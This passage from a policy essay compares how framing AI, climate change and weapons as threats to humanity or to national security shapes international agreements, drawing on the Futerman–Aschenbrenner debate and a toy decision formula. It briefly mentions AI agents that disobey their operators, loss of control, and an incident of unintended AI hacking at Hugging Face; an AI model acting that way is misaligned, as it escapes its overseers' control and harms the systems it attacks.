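Ten cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four are about the same weapon and two about the same warming planet. The AI case is also unfinished. Even the partial successes had limits. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention, which had no inspection system. Fears of nuclear winter may have encouraged arms control, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads. Hatz reports that scholars who study nuclear history for AI policy recognise the limits of learning from a single case. Futerman answers that historical comparison is limited but useful, and that Aschenbrenner relies on it too.

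Another difficulty is that Sears counts macrosecuritization as a failure whenever states do not sufficiently reduce the danger, so failure leaves people in danger by definition. When a reader objected that Futerman had seemed to offer this as evidence, Futerman admitted that he had worded the point badly. He called the definition "quite slippery", since humanity-wide framing might fail while governments still took effective action for other reasons. The ozone treaty may be an example. It is worth testing whether national framing makes an effective response less likely, but researchers would have to record the framing and the response separately.

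Even then, rivalry could lead governments both to use national-security language and to refuse cooperation, in which case different language would change little. *High vs. Low AGI* supports part of this objection by arguing that strategic competition makes audiences more willing to accept security claims. So does Sears's own theory, which treats the balance of power as one of the conditions that decide which framing wins. In the atomic case, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech in New York. He was reacting to Hiroshima, and a differently worded speech was unlikely to stop him.

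Stephen Clare made a similar point in a reply to Futerman that appears with *Against Aschenbrenner*. He thought Futerman had treated the choice between national and humanity-wide framing as a choice between stories and had left out incentives. Aschenbrenner had doubted an AI treaty because a state could gain so much by secretly breaking it and racing ahead that every other state would expect it to. Clare also thought critics had to compare the risks of securitization with the risks of trying to cooperate, which might include dangerous AI spreading to more countries or a stable authoritarian regime.

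Futerman conceded that he had slightly understated how much Aschenbrenner considered a treaty, but replied that the instability depends on how states behave. If states mainly want to survive and do not always seek more power, two rivals might both prefer to give up a technology that would upset the balance between them. He also repeated that predicting an inevitable race can help cause one, and argued that even if a pause were impossible, national-security framing would not necessarily be the best remaining choice. Futerman accepted that his argument would not persuade someone confident that cooperation is very difficult, that AI is fairly easy to make safe, and that an American lead produces the best future. The dispute depends mostly on these beliefs, and Sears's cases provide little evidence about how easy AI is to make safe.

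The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach an agreement in 1946 but succeeded in 1968 and 1972, so their rivalry alone cannot explain the different outcomes. But changes in national interest explain the later agreements at least as well as changes in framing do. Framing probably matters most when leaders are undecided, as Truman was, and much less when one government has already made up its mind.

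### Who can speak for humanity

Some readers also doubted that AI can be framed as a threat to all humanity. Futerman gives several reasons for hope. The heads of leading AI companies have publicly said that their products might threaten human survival, so they would find it harder to deny the danger than oil companies did. Halting the most advanced AI development would disrupt far fewer lives than rapidly ending the use of fossil fuels. And no state has superintelligence yet, so none would have to give up a weapon it already possessed, as the United States would have had to do with the atomic bomb in 1946.

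These are reasonable points, though the last one weakens as systems improve. The American reaction to Amodei's warning at the UN Security Council also suggests that admissions by company heads are not enough.

Governments also mean different things when they call AI dangerous. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that American institutions tend to treat the threats as risks to manage through markets and sector-by-sector assessment, European institutions as possible violations of rights and law, and Chinese institutions as threats to social stability and national development. These governments could all sign a statement about protecting humanity and then protect different things. A narrow agreement on incidents or biological weapons would depend less on a shared philosophy.

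Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks the main remedy for nuclear danger is to restore relations between the great powers and move towards "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together. This suggests that better relations may have to come first and language about humanity may become persuasive afterwards, which is not the order many advocates hope for.

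In the subtitle of *Existential security*, their response to Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether existential security would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Whoever speaks for humanity can also claim the right to give orders in its name. The Soviet government suspected Baruch of something similar, and developing countries had the same fear when the Security Council took up climate change.

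### Climate change and AI compared

Sears's theory covers both climate change and AI, but the two differ in ways that affect how much studying one reveals about the other.

| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Does the lesson from climate policy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Builds over decades | Could come within years, and an incident can unfold in days | Partly: lasting institutions still matter but may arrive too late |
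| Who must change | Nearly every government and industry | For now, a small number of developers and chip suppliers | Mostly not: security agencies have more direct influence over the source |
| Adversary | None | Real for misuse and state rivalry; no hostile person for loss of control | Yes: security institutions tend to look for one |
| Visibility of damage | Storms and droughts are visible, but the role of emissions is not | Small incidents are visible; the worst harm may come without warning | Partly: visible damage brings attention mainly to that kind of damage |
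| Cost of restraint | Spread across the economy | Concentrated among developers, investors and states that want a lead | Yes: cheap protection wins support before restraint does |
| Military advantage from the source of danger | Very little | Possibly large | No: framing that changed little for emissions could speed up AI |

The difference in speed affects advocates in two ways. The UK institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between one annual threat assessment and the next, and a campaign as long as the one for a climate resolution at the Security Council would be far too slow. Deudney's warning that alarm fades matters a great deal if control has to last for decades, but less for a decision that takes a few weeks, such as delaying one release.

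Security institutions can also do more to address AI risk at its source than they could for climate change. Even if the Pentagon had stopped emitting altogether, American emissions would not have fallen by much, whereas an agency that can examine the most advanced models before release deals directly with the companies that make them. Hatz describes proposals to go further by controlling advanced chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Access to security institutions may therefore be more valuable for AI than it was for climate change, but it is also more dangerous if those institutions want the models for themselves. The number of developers may not stay small, because anyone can copy a model once its files are public or stolen.

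A disobedient AI agent fits a list of hostile people and states no better than a drought does, so the experience with climate change applies almost unchanged here. But officials dealing with climate change had no obvious enemy to focus on instead. With AI, they have a real rival in China, which has made its ambitions public, so a warning about loss of control can much more easily turn into a warning about China.

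Visible damage helped persuade people to take atomic diplomacy seriously. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* points out that the world had seen nuclear weapons destroy cities, and that future technologies may cause no comparable harm before governments have to decide how to control them. The attack on Hugging Face, unlike most droughts, was visible and had an identifiable source. But it led to a promise about unintended hacking, much as flooded bases led Congress to ask for lists of vulnerable bases. People tend to guard against the harm they have already seen, and a small accident may not persuade them that a much larger one is possible.

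The sacrifices restraint requires are harder to compare. As Futerman says, a pause in developing the most advanced models would not affect most people's heating, food or transport. But it would delay any medicines or other benefits those models might have brought, and investors with a lot to lose would oppose it. Countries agreed to the ozone treaty partly because companies could sell something else. The most capable AI has no obvious substitute, unless safer systems can do nearly as much.

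### A danger that may also be a weapon

The last row of the table matters most for the choice of framing. A state that lets its factories emit more carbon dioxide gains some cheap energy, but its army does not become stronger than a rival's because the planet is warmer. A state that builds more advanced AI may gain better weapons, better intelligence and a faster economy. A simple expression shows why the same speech could have different effects on the two problems. Suppose a government weighs up whether to continue a dangerous activity by adding

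$$G = b + r\,a - h$$

Here *b* is the ordinary economic benefit, *a* is the advantage over a rival, *r* is how much the government fears that rival, and *h* is the harm the government expects from the activity. The government continues the activity if *G* is above zero.

For emissions, *a* is close to zero, so if *b* is 3 and *h* is 1, *G* is 2 however much the government fears its rival. A warning about national security might make officials take the damage more seriously and raise *h* to 2, but *G* would still be 1 and the emissions would continue. The expected harm stays low partly because other countries cause most of the warming and suffer much of the damage. This is roughly what happened in the United States, where security language helped win funding for sea walls and microgrids, but other forces mostly shaped national emissions policy.

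For AI, suppose that *b* is 3, *a* is 2 and *h* is 4. A government that doesn't fear its rival (*r* = 0) has a *G* of −1 and holds back. An official then warns that AI is a threat to national security, which raises *h* to 5 and *r* to 1. *G* becomes 0, and the government is no longer sure it should hold back. If *r* rises to 2, *G* is 2 and the government goes ahead, even though it thinks AI is more dangerous than before. These numbers are invented, and as in the two-state game, a warning mainly about the technology could make the government more likely to hold back. But a clumsy warning about AI can increase the danger, whereas one about emissions mostly wastes effort.

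Rivalry can even help with climate change. A country that tries to beat China at making solar panels, batteries or heat pumps speeds up the replacement of fossil fuels, and Biden's use of the Defense Production Act supported that shift. In AI, however, the United States and China are competing to build technology that may be dangerous, although they could also compete over safety tools if buyers or governments demanded them.

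However, the military advantage of AI is uncertain, and leaders' beliefs about it can change. Biological weapons are the most encouraging of Sears's cases in this respect. President Nixon gave them up in 1969, three years before the international convention, partly because his advisers thought they were unreliable in battle and added little to a country that already had nuclear weapons. The warning that AI may disobey its operators is a similar argument, since an army has little use for a weapon that may attack the wrong target. It appeals to a defence ministry's own interests without relying on fear of a rival.

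The comparison with biological weapons has limits. Germs had no civilian market comparable to AI's, and developers may eventually make AI reliable enough for armed forces while leaving rarer and more serious failures unsolved. The Soviet programme also showed that a government can sign a ban and secretly continue. Software is easier to hide than a germ factory, though the data centres used to train the largest models are not. Research by Baker, which Hatz reviews, suggests that checking compliance could become no harder than it has been in nuclear arms control, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the necessary methods in advance.
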